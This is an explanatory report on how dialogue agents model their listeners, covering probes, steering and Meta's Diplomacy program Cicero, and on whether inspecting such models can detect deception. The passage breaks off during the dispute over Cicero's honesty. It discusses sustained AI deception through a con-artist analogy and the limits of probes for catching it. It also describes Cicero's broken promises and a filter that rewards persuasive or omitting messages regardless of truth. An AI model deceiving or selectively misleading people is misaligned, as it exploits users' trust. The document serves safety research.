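# Models of the listener inside dialogue agents, and whether reading them can reveal manipulation

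## What a listener model is and why anyone would want to read one

A dialogue agent is a computer program that holds a conversation. Its listener model is the part of its computation that predicts the beliefs, intentions or actions of whoever it is talking to. In a few systems, a separate module outputs these predictions, and anyone can read them. In chat assistants, they are encoded in the internal states of a neural network, and researchers have to decode them. Much of the interest in decoding them comes from AI safety, because a program that deceives or manipulates people over any length of time has to predict how they will react.

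People make such predictions all the time. A traveller walks up to the information booth in a railway station and asks, "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" The attendant answers, "Gate 10," although the traveller never mentioned a gate. Kass and Finin (1988) take this exchange from earlier work by Allen and Perrault. In *Modeling the User in Natural Language Systems*, they explain that the attendant assumes the traveller wants to board or meet the train, looks for anything that might prevent this, and concludes that the traveller does not know where the train is.

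That answer rests on predictions about the traveller's beliefs (they don't know which gate to use), intentions (they want to reach the train) and actions (they will walk to whichever gate the attendant names). These usually fit together, but a false belief can lead to an action that defeats the intention. If a spiteful attendant falsely says "Gate 12", the traveller still wants to reach the train but walks to the wrong gate. The attendant needs the same listener model to mislead the traveller as to help them.

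*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) puts this into symbols. The listener has a belief b over the possible states s of the world, a set of actions a, and a reward function r(s, a), which represents the listener's intentions. A policy is in general a probability distribution over actions, but this listener's policy always picks the action with the highest expected reward, Σ b(s)·r(s, a). The listener is also naïve, meaning that it assigns a probability of 1 − ε to anything the speaker states. If ε is 0.05, a traveller who hears "Gate 12" gives Gate 12 a probability of 95% and goes there. A speaker with this model can therefore predict what the listener will do after hearing any possible sentence, true or false.

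### Explicit and implicit models

Programmers wrote the listener models in early dialogue systems by hand. These were usually called "user models". In this report, "user model" means the listener model of a chat assistant in particular. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) described Grundy, a program that recommended novels. Grundy asked people to describe themselves, and certain words triggered a stereotype, a cluster of traits that tend to occur together. The program copied those traits into its model of the person and kept them until better information overrode them. Rich acknowledged that this was crude, but in the experiments in *Building and Exploiting User Models* (1979), the stereotypes contributed significantly to useful models.

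By 1988 there were enough such systems for Kass and Finin to classify them. They first defined a user model as any knowledge about the user, explicit or implicit, that a system uses to improve the interaction, but objected that this was far too broad. Even a FORTRAN compiler has an implicit model of its user, since its designers made assumptions about programmers. Kass and Finin were interested in explicit models, which are kept in a separate module and represented so that other parts of the program can query and reason about them. Cicero, Meta's program for playing the board game Diplomacy, has a listener model that is explicit in this sense. A chat assistant's listener model is implicit, but unlike the compiler's, it comes from training rather than from designers' assumptions.

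Some of the hand-built models could represent a user's mistaken beliefs. The simplest design, the overlay model, records only which of the system's own facts the user knows, so it cannot represent a false belief. A perturbation model allows the user's beliefs to differ from the system's. The ROMPER program used one to correct misconceptions, such as the belief that a whale is a fish.

Other systems simulated the listener before speaking. HAM-ANS, which dealt with hotel rooms, ran a planned reply through its own language-understanding component to check that the reply was not so short as to mislead. IMP, the system behind Jameson's *Impression Monitoring in Evaluation-Oriented Dialog* (1983), used a similar loop to predict how a reply would change a customer's opinion of an apartment. As Kass and Finin describe it, IMP could take on a bias for or against the apartment. With a favourable bias,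 it volunteered extra good points and softened the bad ones with qualifiers, while appearing objective. A program with an inspectable listener model was therefore slanting its answers four decades ago. But the bias was a setting of the speaker, and an honest system could have used the same simulation of the customer just as well.

The next step was to learn the model from data. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built an observer network, the ToMnet, that predicts what simple agents will do next as they move around a grid. (These agents don't talk, so the ToMnet models agents in general, of which listeners are one kind.) One part of the network turns an agent's past episodes into a vector that summarises its character. A second turns the current episode so far into a vector for its present mental state. A third takes both vectors and the current state of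 the grid, and outputs a probability for each possible next move.

ToMnet's developers used the false-belief test from developmental psychology to find out whether it tracked beliefs or only facts. In the classic Sally-Anne version, a child sees Sally leave an object in one place, then sees it moved while Sally isn't looking. The experimenter asks where Sally thinks the object is. The test works because Sally's belief is now false. If she had seen the move, a child could answer correctly by saying where the object is, without considering her beliefs.

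In the grid version, an agent that can see only a 5 × 5 window spots the blue object it prefers, but has to visit another square before coming back for it. When it gets there, the objects sometimes swap places. If the swap happens in view, the agent becomes much less likely to turn back. If it happens out of view, the agent heads for the old location. The ToMnet receives the whole grid, including the swap, and still predicts that the agent will go to the old location after a swap it couldn't see. The ToMnet's estimate of what the agent can see is slightly imprecise, and it somewhat overestimates the effect of distant swaps.

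A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) reran the core experiments with a variant of the network. The predictions were accurate, but the paper attributes this mostly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which consisted of false-belief scenarios. The original paper by Rabinowitz and colleagues partly answers this objection, because a ToMnet trained without any swaps produced qualitatively the same results. Memorised swaps are therefore unlikely to explain the original network's results, though it could have relied on other shortcuts that a small, regular world might offer.

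They also built a version with a readable belief output. They trained the observed agents to report where they believed each object was, then trained the ToMnet to predict those reports from behaviour alone. This method needs labelled beliefs, which people do not usually supply. The reports also had no influence on the agents' moves, since the two were separate outputs of the same hidden state. A readout can therefore be accurate yet play no part in the behaviour it is meant to explain.

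### Activations, probes and steering

With chat assistants there is no belief output to consult, and one has to start from the network's raw numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard picture. A language model splits text into word fragments and holds a vector of numbers for each one. The text then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to every vector:

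new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The attention part moves information between fragments, so a remark in the user's first sentence can alter the vector at the last. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part reworks each vector separately. These vectors are the model's activations. A single number in them often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers can't look up the user's age by reading one number. When they do find such information, it often lies along a direction, which is a weighted combination of many numbers. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that language models infer attributes of their users and adapt to them, yet these inferences remain hard to inspect.

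A probe is a small classifier used to find such a direction. The researcher collects labeled texts, records the model's activations h at some layer for each one, and fits weights W and an offset b so that W·h + b predicts the label. If the probe also does well on texts it was not fitted on, the property is decodable from that layer.

Steering changes a model's activations to see how its output changes. The researcher picks a vector v, often the difference between the average activations of two groups of examples or the weights of a probe, and adds α·v to the activations while the model is writing, where α sets the strength. If the replies shift as predicted, the direction has some causal influence on them. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding more than that, because the added vector may disturb several things at once, and a direction that works on one task may fail on another.

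### Why a successful probe is not enough

Even if a probe reads some property of the user almost perfectly, the model may not use that information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observes that early work largely assumed it did. Kwon gives a recent example of a probe reading information that the model does not use.

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, wrote 120 messages from people sharing something they made, such as a birdhouse. The messages come in pairs with identical closing sentences. In one the sender wants recognition ("I'm proud of this one"), and in the other they want criticism ("Be blunt"). A probe read the activations of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model just before it replied. On phrasings absent from the probe's training, it scored 0.74 at layer 6 and 1.00 at layer 24. A text baseline, a classifier that sees only which words occur, scored 0.48, which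 is chance. So the activations contained information about what the sender wanted that the baseline could not get from the words. Yet when the sender wanted recognition, the model still gave unsolicited feedback 35% of the time.

Steering raised that figure to 98%. The obvious steering vector, the difference of averages at layer 24, did not work, so Kwon used a probe's weights instead and searched for a better layer, settling on layer 30. The vector that worked is therefore closely related to what the probe read at layer 24, but may not be the same. The model also made some use of the information before steering, since senders who asked for criticism got feedback more often. Only three of the six models Kwon compared showed a clear gap between what the probe could read and what the model did.

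Besides picking up information the model doesn't use, a probe can mislead by detecting something that is only correlated with the feature it is meant to find. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates this with activations that do not contain the feature. When the feature was unrelated to the network's main task, the probe scored about 50%, as it should. As the correlation between the two grew, the probe's accuracy rose, even though the feature was still absent from the activations. In a user model, a probe for "this user is gullible" might likewise be detecting bad spelling. A powerful enough probe can even find patterns in noise.

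One partial remedy is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much better it does on the real ones. Another is to delete the probe's direction from the activations and check whether behaviour changes. A change suggests that the model was using the information, provided the deletion removed nothing else. But the model may also hold the same information elsewhere, so unchanged behaviour is only weak evidence that it wasn't using it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm.

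Barez and colleagues allow that a probe can be valuable for detection even when nobody knows whether the model uses the information the probe finds. But they also list judging a model's safety from probe results among the inappropriate uses of probing, and for listener models this caution seems right. If a chat assistant's activations record that a user is easily led, that is not wrongdoing in itself. It matters whether the record shapes the reply, and a probe alone cannot establish that.

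### The argument for looking at the listener model

The safety argument for reading listener models appears in *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 blog post from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The post compares a deceptive AI system to a con artist. A long con depends on the victim's trust, and a single claim that the victim finds unbelievable can end it. To keep a complicated set of lies believable, the con artist needs a good model of what this particular victim believes and will accept. A deceptive AI system would need a similar model of its user, which makes the listener model a natural place to look for sustained deception. If the network represents what it has inferred about the user, interpretability tools might be able to read it. The post describes an ideal outcome as a complete, real-time view of the model's understanding of the current user.

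The post backs this up with an experiment in which GPT-3.5 predicted facts about a writer from about 300 words of their dating-profile essay. It got gender right 86% of the time, compared with 50% for a baseline that used only the population's proportions. The figures were 79% and 56% for education, and 82% and 60% for ethnicity. It did worse than the baseline on sexuality, and its probabilities for age were no better than the baseline's. Removing profiles with words that gave away the writer's gender barely changed the results.

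GPT-3.5 is very old now, and in a later review of the post, its author expects current models to do much better. A larger problem is that the evidence falls short of the argument in two ways. GPT-3.5 made these guesses when asked, which does not show that it makes them unasked in ordinary conversation. And a con artist cares far more about credulity and beliefs than about education. The post concedes this second point and offers demographics as a first step, chosen because labelled data existed.

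Even granting the premise, a listener model could provide evidence of deception, but an unremarkable one would not rule deception out. Sustained deception of a particular person may require a detailed model of that person, whereas a fraudulent email to a million strangers requires only a rough idea of people in general.

A detailed listener model would not prove that the speaker is manipulative. The post points out that a language model should explain gravity very differently to an eight-year-old and to a physics postgraduate, which requires some estimate of who is asking. TAILOR, one of the systems Kass and Finin survey, told novices how an object works and experts how its parts fit together. ROMPER had to represent a user's false belief to correct it, and a swindler would represent the same belief to exploit it. Tact also depends on predicting what will hurt. A detector that flagged every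 detailed model of a user would flag every good teacher, so it would have to detect something about how the speaker uses the model, and people disagree about which uses are manipulative.

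## How Cicero predicted what other players would do

One part of Cicero estimates how likely each opponent is to give each possible set of orders this turn. These probabilities are its listener model, and other parts of the program use them to choose Cicero's own orders and messages. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how the program computes them.

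In Diplomacy, seven players compete for a map of Europe divided into 75 regions. Of these, 34 are supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins outright. On a normal turn, players first negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders simultaneously, one for each army or fleet. A unit can hold its place, move, or support another unit, including another player's, and a fleet can carry an army across water. Players need help from their neighbours because an unsupported attack on a defended region usually ends in a standoff. But promises are not binding, so a neighbour who has agreed to support an attack may launch one instead, and nobody finds out until all the orders are revealed. Meta's researchers developed much of their prediction method in the "no-press" variant, where players cannot talk at all.

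### Why imitation and self-play both fall short

One way to predict people's moves is imitation learning, which trains a network on records of human games until it gives high probability to the moves people made. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) notes that in games with complex planning, networks trained this way are much weaker than the experts they copy. In chess, for example, the strongest of the Maia imitation models learned from players rated 1900 to 1999, but it appears to play below their average level in all but the fastest games.

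An imitation model is easier to fool when it also reads the players' messages. In *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) give an example in which such a model assigns a probability of about 94% to England sending an army to Norway. When they add a message in which Russia thanks England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, the model assigns 85% to Belgium, even though England never agreed to this. They explain that people rarely send such thanks unless there has been an agreement. The model has learned that thanks and moves go together, but not that the agreement causes both, so anyone could exploit it by sending thanks for an agreement that was never made.

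The main alternative is self-play, in which a program plays copies of itself and learns which moves win. This works very well in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. But games with cooperation allow many conventions, and self-play may settle on ones that no human uses. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest example, since agents that learned to communicate only with each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

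Their evidence includes results from DORA, a program trained by self-play without human data. It was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy, but in 50 seven-player games with people it averaged 13% of the points, slightly less than an equal share of 14.3%. It also predicted people poorly: Jacob and colleagues found that its preferred orders matched the ones people chose only 29.1% of the time. A related program that began from human data and then trained by self-play reached 37.8%.

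### How piKL works

piKL combines the two approaches. It assumes that each player wants a high score but also tends to play the way people usually do. An imitation-learned policy, called the anchor policy and written τ, represents the usual way of playing. Player i then chooses a policy π_i to maximise

U_i(π_i, π_−i) = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ · KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here π_−i stands for everyone else's policies and u_i is the player's expected score. The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the anchor:

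KL(π_i ‖ τ_i) = Σ π_i(a) · log(π_i(a) / τ_i(a))

The sum runs over all the player's actions, where an action is a complete set of orders for that player's units. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the player favours actions that are unlikely under the anchor. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from the anchor.

The best policy has a simple form if the other players' policies stay fixed. Write Q(a) for the expected score of action a. At the optimum, the player gains nothing by shifting a little probability from one action to another, so the quantity Q(a) − λ · log(π(a)/τ(a)) must be the same for all of them. Solving for π(a) gives

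π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

where the symbol ∝ means that one rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In other words, piKL takes the anchor's probability for each action and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the action's value.

Suppose a speaker has asked a neighbour for support. Given their conversation and the board, the anchor policy gives a 0.7 chance that the neighbour will support the speaker and a 0.3 chance of an attack. With the speaker's policy held fixed, supporting is worth 0.30 to the neighbour and attacking is worth 0.35, on a scale where 1 is the maximum score. The anchor's odds of support are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33 to 1. Because support is worth 0.05 less than attack, piKL multiplies those odds by exp(−0.05/λ).

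| λ | Multiplier | Odds of support | Predicted chance of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.951 | 2.22 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.607 | 1.42 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.02 |

When λ is large, the prediction stays close to what people usually do after such a conversation. When λ is small, piKL treats the neighbour as a calculating player who will break an agreement for a gain of 0.05. Brown and colleagues interpret λ as the advantage in expected score that multiplies the odds of choosing the better action by e, about 2.7.

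A single step was enough only because the speaker's policy was fixed. In a real game, the value of attacking depends on whether the speaker defends, and the value of defending depends on whether the neighbour attacks. piKL therefore repeats the calculation for all players. On iteration t, it works out the value of each action against the others' current average policies, uses the formula above to get a new policy π_new, and mixes that into the running average:

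π_t = ((t − 1)/t) · π_(t−1) + (1/t) · π_new

By the hundredth iteration, the newest policy counts for only 1% of the average. This damps the swings that can occur when each side keeps responding to the other's latest plan. The process provably converges to an equilibrium, where no player could raise their own U_i by changing only their own policy. If the anchor gives every action the same probability, the result is an older model of imperfect decision-makers called quantal response equilibrium, in which the probability of a mistake falls exponentially as the loss it causes grows.

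### How well piKL predicted human moves

Jacob and colleagues tested piKL on no-press Diplomacy in 2021–22. They measured how accurately it predicted orders in 226 human games held out of training, and how well it played in 700 games against six copies of the imitation policy. At λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it played even better. It scored about 5% higher than search without an anchor and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately.

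So in Diplomacy the anchor made a strong player much more human-like, but Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that planning did not clearly improve on imitation's accuracy. They did find small improvements in chess and Go using a related search method. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for the strongest Maia model on players of its own level, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals. The Cicero supplement cites this work for the claim that piKL models strong human players better than imitation alone, and lists Diplomacy among the games. That claim goes further than the original results if it refers to prediction accuracy in Diplomacy.

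A better argument for using piKL in Cicero is that it makes the predictions harder to manipulate. If sending the army to Belgium would be bad for England, the value term lowers the probability of that move, which the false thank-you message had raised. Brown and colleagues state that planning eliminates the weakness, though they give no success rate. Judging by the formula, "eliminates" seems too strong, because when two actions are worth the same to a player, the exponential factor cancels out and the anchor's mistake remains in the prediction.

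### From piKL to a prediction for each opponent

With a single value of λ, all players are modeled as equally attached to convention. DiL-piKL (short for "distributional lambda piKL") uses a probability distribution over λ instead. On every iteration, it draws a value for each player and uses it to compute that player's policy. In the no-press paper, Bakhtin and colleagues interpret the values as types of player. The higher a player's λ, the more closely they stick to what people usually do rather than pursuing the best result, and nobody knows in advance which type an opponent is. Two programs built on this method had the highest average scores among regular participants in a 200-game tournament with people, although the margins of error were wide.

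Cicero used six equally likely values of λ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.3. In the worked example, these values give probabilities of roughly 0, 0, 0.01, 0.31, 0.58 and 0.66 that the neighbour supports the speaker. The average is 0.26, so Cicero would have expected an attack but seen a substantial chance of cooperation. In practice, it also rescaled λ to suit the position. It raised λ when the likely scores varied widely, because the designers had noticed informally that people seem less sensitive to small differences in value in such positions. On the first turn, it multiplied λ by ten to match the variety of openings that people play.

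Conversation enters the calculation through the anchor policy. Meta's researchers trained a language model on 40,408 online games with dialogue, containing about 12.9 million messages, to predict every player's orders from the board, the recent orders and the messages that one player could see. The expected scores come from a separate network, trained through self-play that stayed close to human play. That network receives the board as input, but not the messages.

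A unit has 26 legal orders on average, so a player with five units has roughly 12 million possible actions, far too many to evaluate them all. Cicero takes 30 samples from the anchor policy and 30 promising actions from a policy learned through self-play, then keeps the 35 most likely under the anchor policy. Its predictions give every other action a probability of zero.

Cicero also has to account for which messages each player has seen. Suppose it is playing Italy and has discussed a move to Venice with Austria. France did not see those messages, so the prediction for France should not depend on them. Cicero therefore runs 256 iterations of DiL-piKL separately for each pairing of itself with an opponent, using anchor policies based on the conversation between the two. In each run, the self-play policy, which ignores all dialogue, supplies the orders for the other five players.

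These separate runs miss any coordination between opponents. For example, Germany may have privately agreed to support France into either Ruhr or Munich. If the separate predictions give each country a 50% chance of choosing Ruhr, then independent draws will send them to different places half the time, even though the real players would almost always match. To correct for this, Cicero samples 1,000 joint actions from the separate predictions and gives each a weight:

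weight = probability when players coordinate / probability when players act independently

Both probabilities come from the self-play policy, which has learned what orders tend to go together. If that policy gave "both Ruhr" and "both Munich" a probability of 0.5 each, each of those pairs would have a weight of 0.5/0.25 = 2, and the mismatched pairs would have a weight of zero. The weighted sample is Cicero's prediction of what all six opponents will do together.

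Finally, Cicero chooses the action with the highest value of

u_i(a_i, π_−i) + λ · log τ_i(a_i), with λ = 0.003

The second term favours actions that fit Cicero's own conversations, but only weakly. An action that is ten times less likely under the anchor needs just 0.007 more expected score to be chosen. In the neighbour's position in the worked example, Cicero would attack, because the extra 0.05 far outweighs a penalty of about 0.0025. Most of the λ values it uses to predict other people are larger than the 0.003 it uses for itself, so it generally predicts that they will follow the conversation more closely than it does, which matters for its broken promises.

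### What an observer can read from Cicero

The most direct way to read Cicero's model of an opponent is to look at the probability it assigns to each of that opponent's shortlisted actions this turn. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a position in which Cicero, playing France, has asked England to end their fight. If England agrees and offers to withdraw, Cicero predicts with 85% probability that England's fleet will leave the Channel, and it pulls back its own fleet. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an English attack with about 90% probability and keeps its armies on the coast. The board is the same in both cases, so the difference in predictions comes from the conversation.

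An observer can also estimate what an opponent would expect Cicero to do. Each pairwise run computes a policy for both Cicero and the opponent, and Cicero's λ varies too because the opponent does not know what type of player Cicero is. The resulting policy for Cicero approximates what the opponent would predict from the board and their shared conversation. Comparing it with the action Cicero has actually chosen would show when that action would surprise the opponent. The estimate is only approximate because the anchor was trained on what players did after such conversations, including when they had lied, and nobody recorded what their partners expected.

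Cicero's predictions directly affect what it does, unlike the belief reports in the grid-world experiment by Rabinowitz and colleagues. Cicero chooses the action that it calculates will do best against the predicted policies, so changing the predictions can change its orders.

Cicero has no explicit record of the opponent's beliefs. The supplement calls a predicted policy a "belief distribution over actions", but the distribution describes Cicero's uncertainty about the opponent. A 60% chance that England will attack is consistent with England doubting the truce, and equally with England believing in the truce and planning to exploit it. The traveller in the railway station had a belief about the gate, an intention and a resulting action. Cicero represents the action and something like the intention (to get a high score), while the conversation changes the prediction through the anchor, without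 an intermediate statement of what the opponent now thinks is true.

For the same reason, Cicero has no variable for whether an opponent trusts it. It also does not explicitly predict whether an incoming message is a lie, relying instead on the anchor and on whether the opponent would gain by doing something else. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero considers how dialogue affects only the current turn, not its relationships with other players over the rest of the game. It generates orders for later turns to help word its messages, but those orders come from an imitation model, not from piKL.

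Neither the article nor the supplement reports how often the final predictions came true in Cicero's games with people. Some indirect evidence suggests that taking conversation into account helped. In simulated games against six imitation agents, a Cicero that sent no messages but used the ones it received scored 13.7%. When it ignored incoming messages too, it scored 10.8%, a difference of slightly less than two standard errors. In the games with people, Cicero's orders and other players' matched up in about 2.6 supported moves per game, compared with 3.5 for human players. Cicero's figure would have been 2.1 with the orders it had planned before any conversation.

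### Separate listener models in later agents

Meta (2022) released Cicero's code, and other researchers have used parts of it. *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* (2025), for instance, applies Cicero's action-predicting models to a conversation between two players to work out what they have agreed to do. *DipLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes a language model to play Diplomacy, describes piKL as background.

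However, general-purpose chat models can now play the full game without any such module. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software that gives a model a description of the board, a list of legal moves, a private diary and a label for its relationship with each other player, from "enemy" to "ally". These labels come closer to representing trust than anything in Cicero. But they don't give probabilities for what a player will do, and the system has no separate policy predictor. If the chat model predicts its opponents' orders, it does so in its diary or in its activations.

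Outside Diplomacy, several recent agents do keep a separate listener model. *BEDA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a small language model, BERT, to estimate whether each fact on a given list is true and whether the other party knows it. The agent mentions true facts that the listener probably knows already when it is cooperating, and true facts that the listener probably doesn't know when it is competing. Li and colleagues tested the competitive version in a game where a keeper tries to send a burglar to the wrong container. With GPT-4.1-nano writing the messages, the keeper succeeded 52.7% of the time without belief estimates, 59.3% with random ones and 73.3% with BERT's. The comparison with random estimates suggests that much of the improvement came from the content of the listener model. This model also gives a more direct reading of beliefs than Cicero does, but it covers only facts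 that someone has listed beforehand, and BERT needs training dialogues in which the right answers are known.

Other modules predict attitudes or hidden roles. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) train a module to estimate how far a listener agrees with possible objections to a claim, and a persuader uses the estimates to choose its arguments. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025), an agent called GRAIL keeps explicit probabilities about which players are secretly on the opposing side. GRAIL won 67% of its games with people, while an agent that relied on a language model's reasoning won 27%. *Cognitive team models in press Diplomacy* (2026) presents an explicit model of how opponents' emotions and perceptions bias their strategies in Diplomacy, the game Cicero played.

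An agent may not use the information in a separate module. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) compares versions of an agent for the party game Werewolf. One version receives a summary of which players are probably werewolves. In another, the system may still maintain the same estimates for later diagnosis, but the agent never receives them. Someone reading only the estimates could not tell which version they came from.

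Researchers can also use a listener's beliefs during training without giving the finished agent a separate module for them. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trains a persuader against a simulated listener, checks the listener's beliefs throughout the conversation, and rewards the persuader based on them. This plausibly teaches the persuader to anticipate how its messages will change those beliefs. But anything it learns about listeners is stored in its weights, so nobody can print it out as they can with Cicero's predictions.

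## How Cicero used those predictions to choose its words, and what they show about its broken promises

Cicero bases every message on an intent, which is a set of orders for its own units and another for the recipient's units. Meta divides the process into four steps: Cicero predicts what everyone will do, refines the prediction through planning and uses it to form an intent, generates several messages that fit the intent, and filters out the bad ones. Its predictions about the recipient affect both what it asks for and which wording it sends.

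### Choosing what to ask for

Cicero's half of the intent is the action its planner currently rates best. Bakhtin and colleagues write that using the real plan "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate", but risks revealing to an enemy where Cicero will attack.

The recipient's half is closer to a request than a forecast. According to Brown and colleagues, Cicero first shortlists actions for the recipient that are at least a tenth as probable as the most probable one. An action must pass this test under both the piKL prediction and a second model, which imitates the plans people tend to discuss at that point in a conversation. From the shortlist, Cicero picks the action with the highest expected score for itself, assuming that Cicero carries out its own half. If no action passes both tests, it uses the second model's top choice.

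In the worked example, piKL predicts that the neighbour will support the speaker with a probability of 0.59 when λ is 0.1. If support is better for the speaker than an attack, the intent will contain support. But the intent could also contain support if the predicted probability were only 0.1, because that is still more than a tenth of 0.9. The predicted policy is therefore a better guide than the intent to what Cicero expects.

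Cicero recalculates its intents each time it sends or receives a message, and when the turn ends it plays the latest one. Its orders for later turns come from the imitation model, so when Cicero promises to do something next year, it has not planned to do it.

### Training the words to match the plan

Cicero writes its messages with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model that Meta trained on the messages of human players. To make the model follow an intent, the researchers had to label every training message with one. Using the orders that players went on to give as the labels would have taught the model to lie. A player about to attack Belgium may well write "I won't attack Belgium", and a model trained on that message paired with the real orders would learn to write such denials whenever its intent was to attack.

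The researchers instead trained a labelling model to predict which orders a conversation implied, and used its predictions as the intents. The denial then gets the label "does not attack Belgium", and the dialogue model learns to write such a denial when the plan is not to attack Belgium.

The labelling model also had to learn from players who meant what they wrote. Brown and colleagues gave each turn a "lie score", based on how likely it was that a message such as "you lied to me last turn" would follow. They removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores, leaving the "truthful" subset. They also cut off each conversation at the message they wanted to label and inserted messages in which both players confirm their orders. On 194 hand-labelled messages, the labelling model's predictions contained the right orders 97% of the time, compared with 77% for the simplest version. The truthful subset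 accounted for the last four points of that improvement. Only the labelling model used this subset, so the dialogue model still learned from every message, including the lies.

Two expert players on Meta's team then rated unfiltered messages written for 126 game situations. They judged 93% to be consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% for a version given the board but no intent. The method seems weakest when Cicero plans to attack the recipient, which is when honesty matters most. People rarely tell their victims about an attack, so the training data contains few messages with a hostile intent towards the recipient. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that hostile plans sometimes produced intents unlike those the model had trained on.

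### Filtering the candidates

Cicero screens its messages with sixteen classifiers that detect nonsense and two filters that use predictions of what players will do. One of these two, the intent-correspondence filter, checks whether a message fits Cicero's own half of the intent. It compares the probability that an action-predicting model gives to Cicero's planned action before and after the candidate message is added to the conversation. If the probability drops by more than 0.005, Cicero discards the message. In a test on 1,013 messages, 20 of which contradicted their intent, the filter caught 65% of the contradictions and also discarded 24% of the other messages.

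The value filter predicts how the recipient will react. For each of eight candidate messages, Cicero does the following:

1. It adds the message to the conversation and gets a new anchor policy from the imitation model.
2. It reruns DiL-piKL between itself and the recipient to get a new predicted policy for the recipient.
3. It calculates the expected score of its own planned action against that policy.

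If the best and worst of the eight differ by at least 0.007 points, or by a factor of at least 1.1, Cicero discards the bottom three and picks at random from those that remain. Otherwise the filter does nothing. Brown and colleagues set the thresholds so that it would apply about 15% of the time. (The main article describes the filter as recomputing the policies of all the players, but the detailed rule in the supplement uses only the recipient's.)

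The filter is meant to stop Cicero from giving away its plans. Brown and colleagues compare this to Rock-Paper-Scissors, where nobody should announce that they are about to play Rock. Human experts compared messages the filter kept with ones it discarded, and when they had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time.

The worked example shows what the filter rewards. Suppose that the neighbour's support is worth 0.6 to the speaker and an attack is worth 0.2. With λ at 0.1, the filter would compare messages like this:

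| Message | Anchor's chance of support | Predicted chance of support | Speaker's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new message | 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| A promise to help the neighbour in return | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| An admission that the speaker wants a region the neighbour is after | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The promise raises the expected score from 0.43 to 0.54 whether or not it is true, because a message affects the score only through the neighbour's predicted reaction, and the neighbour can't see the speaker's plan. The filter would give the honest admission a low score and probably discard it.

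Cicero's honesty therefore depended mostly on the intents and partly on the correspondence filter. With the value filter but no intents, Cicero would have favoured whatever claims helped it most. Because of the intents, most candidate messages already fit the plan, and the value filter mainly determined what Cicero left out. Omissions can mislead people too, since a player who hears only the friendly parts of a plan may well draw the wrong conclusion.

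### How well Cicero played

Between August and October 2022, Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league that allowed five minutes for each round of negotiation. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. Meta did not tell the opponents that they were playing against a program, and no in-game message indicated that anyone suspected this.

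It is less clear how much the conversation contributed. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven copies could send messages. The most useful kind of message gained a player 0.2 supply centres compared with sending random messages from old games, a difference within the margin of error. Playing France instead of Russia made a larger difference, gaining a player 2.8 centres.

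But copies of Cicero may be poor substitutes for people. Brown and colleagues found that sending more messages to a copy of Cicero barely changed the result, while agents that simply imitate humans were very easy to win over with many messages. Against six of these imitation agents, Cicero scored 32.0% with its intents and filters and 35.5% without them, apparently because it sent more messages without them. Neither experiment shows that honest messages win games, but neither included opponents who might hold a grudge.

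### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that they made Cicero's dialogue "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, another of Cicero's creators, went further and said it is "designed to never intentionally backstab", as quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* reported that the creators had deliberately removed its ability to lie.

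In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) searched the game transcripts and came to the opposite conclusion. They define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. By this definition, a system can deceive without having beliefs or goals of its own. They also hold that an honest commitment requires the speaker to mean it when making it and then to keep it.

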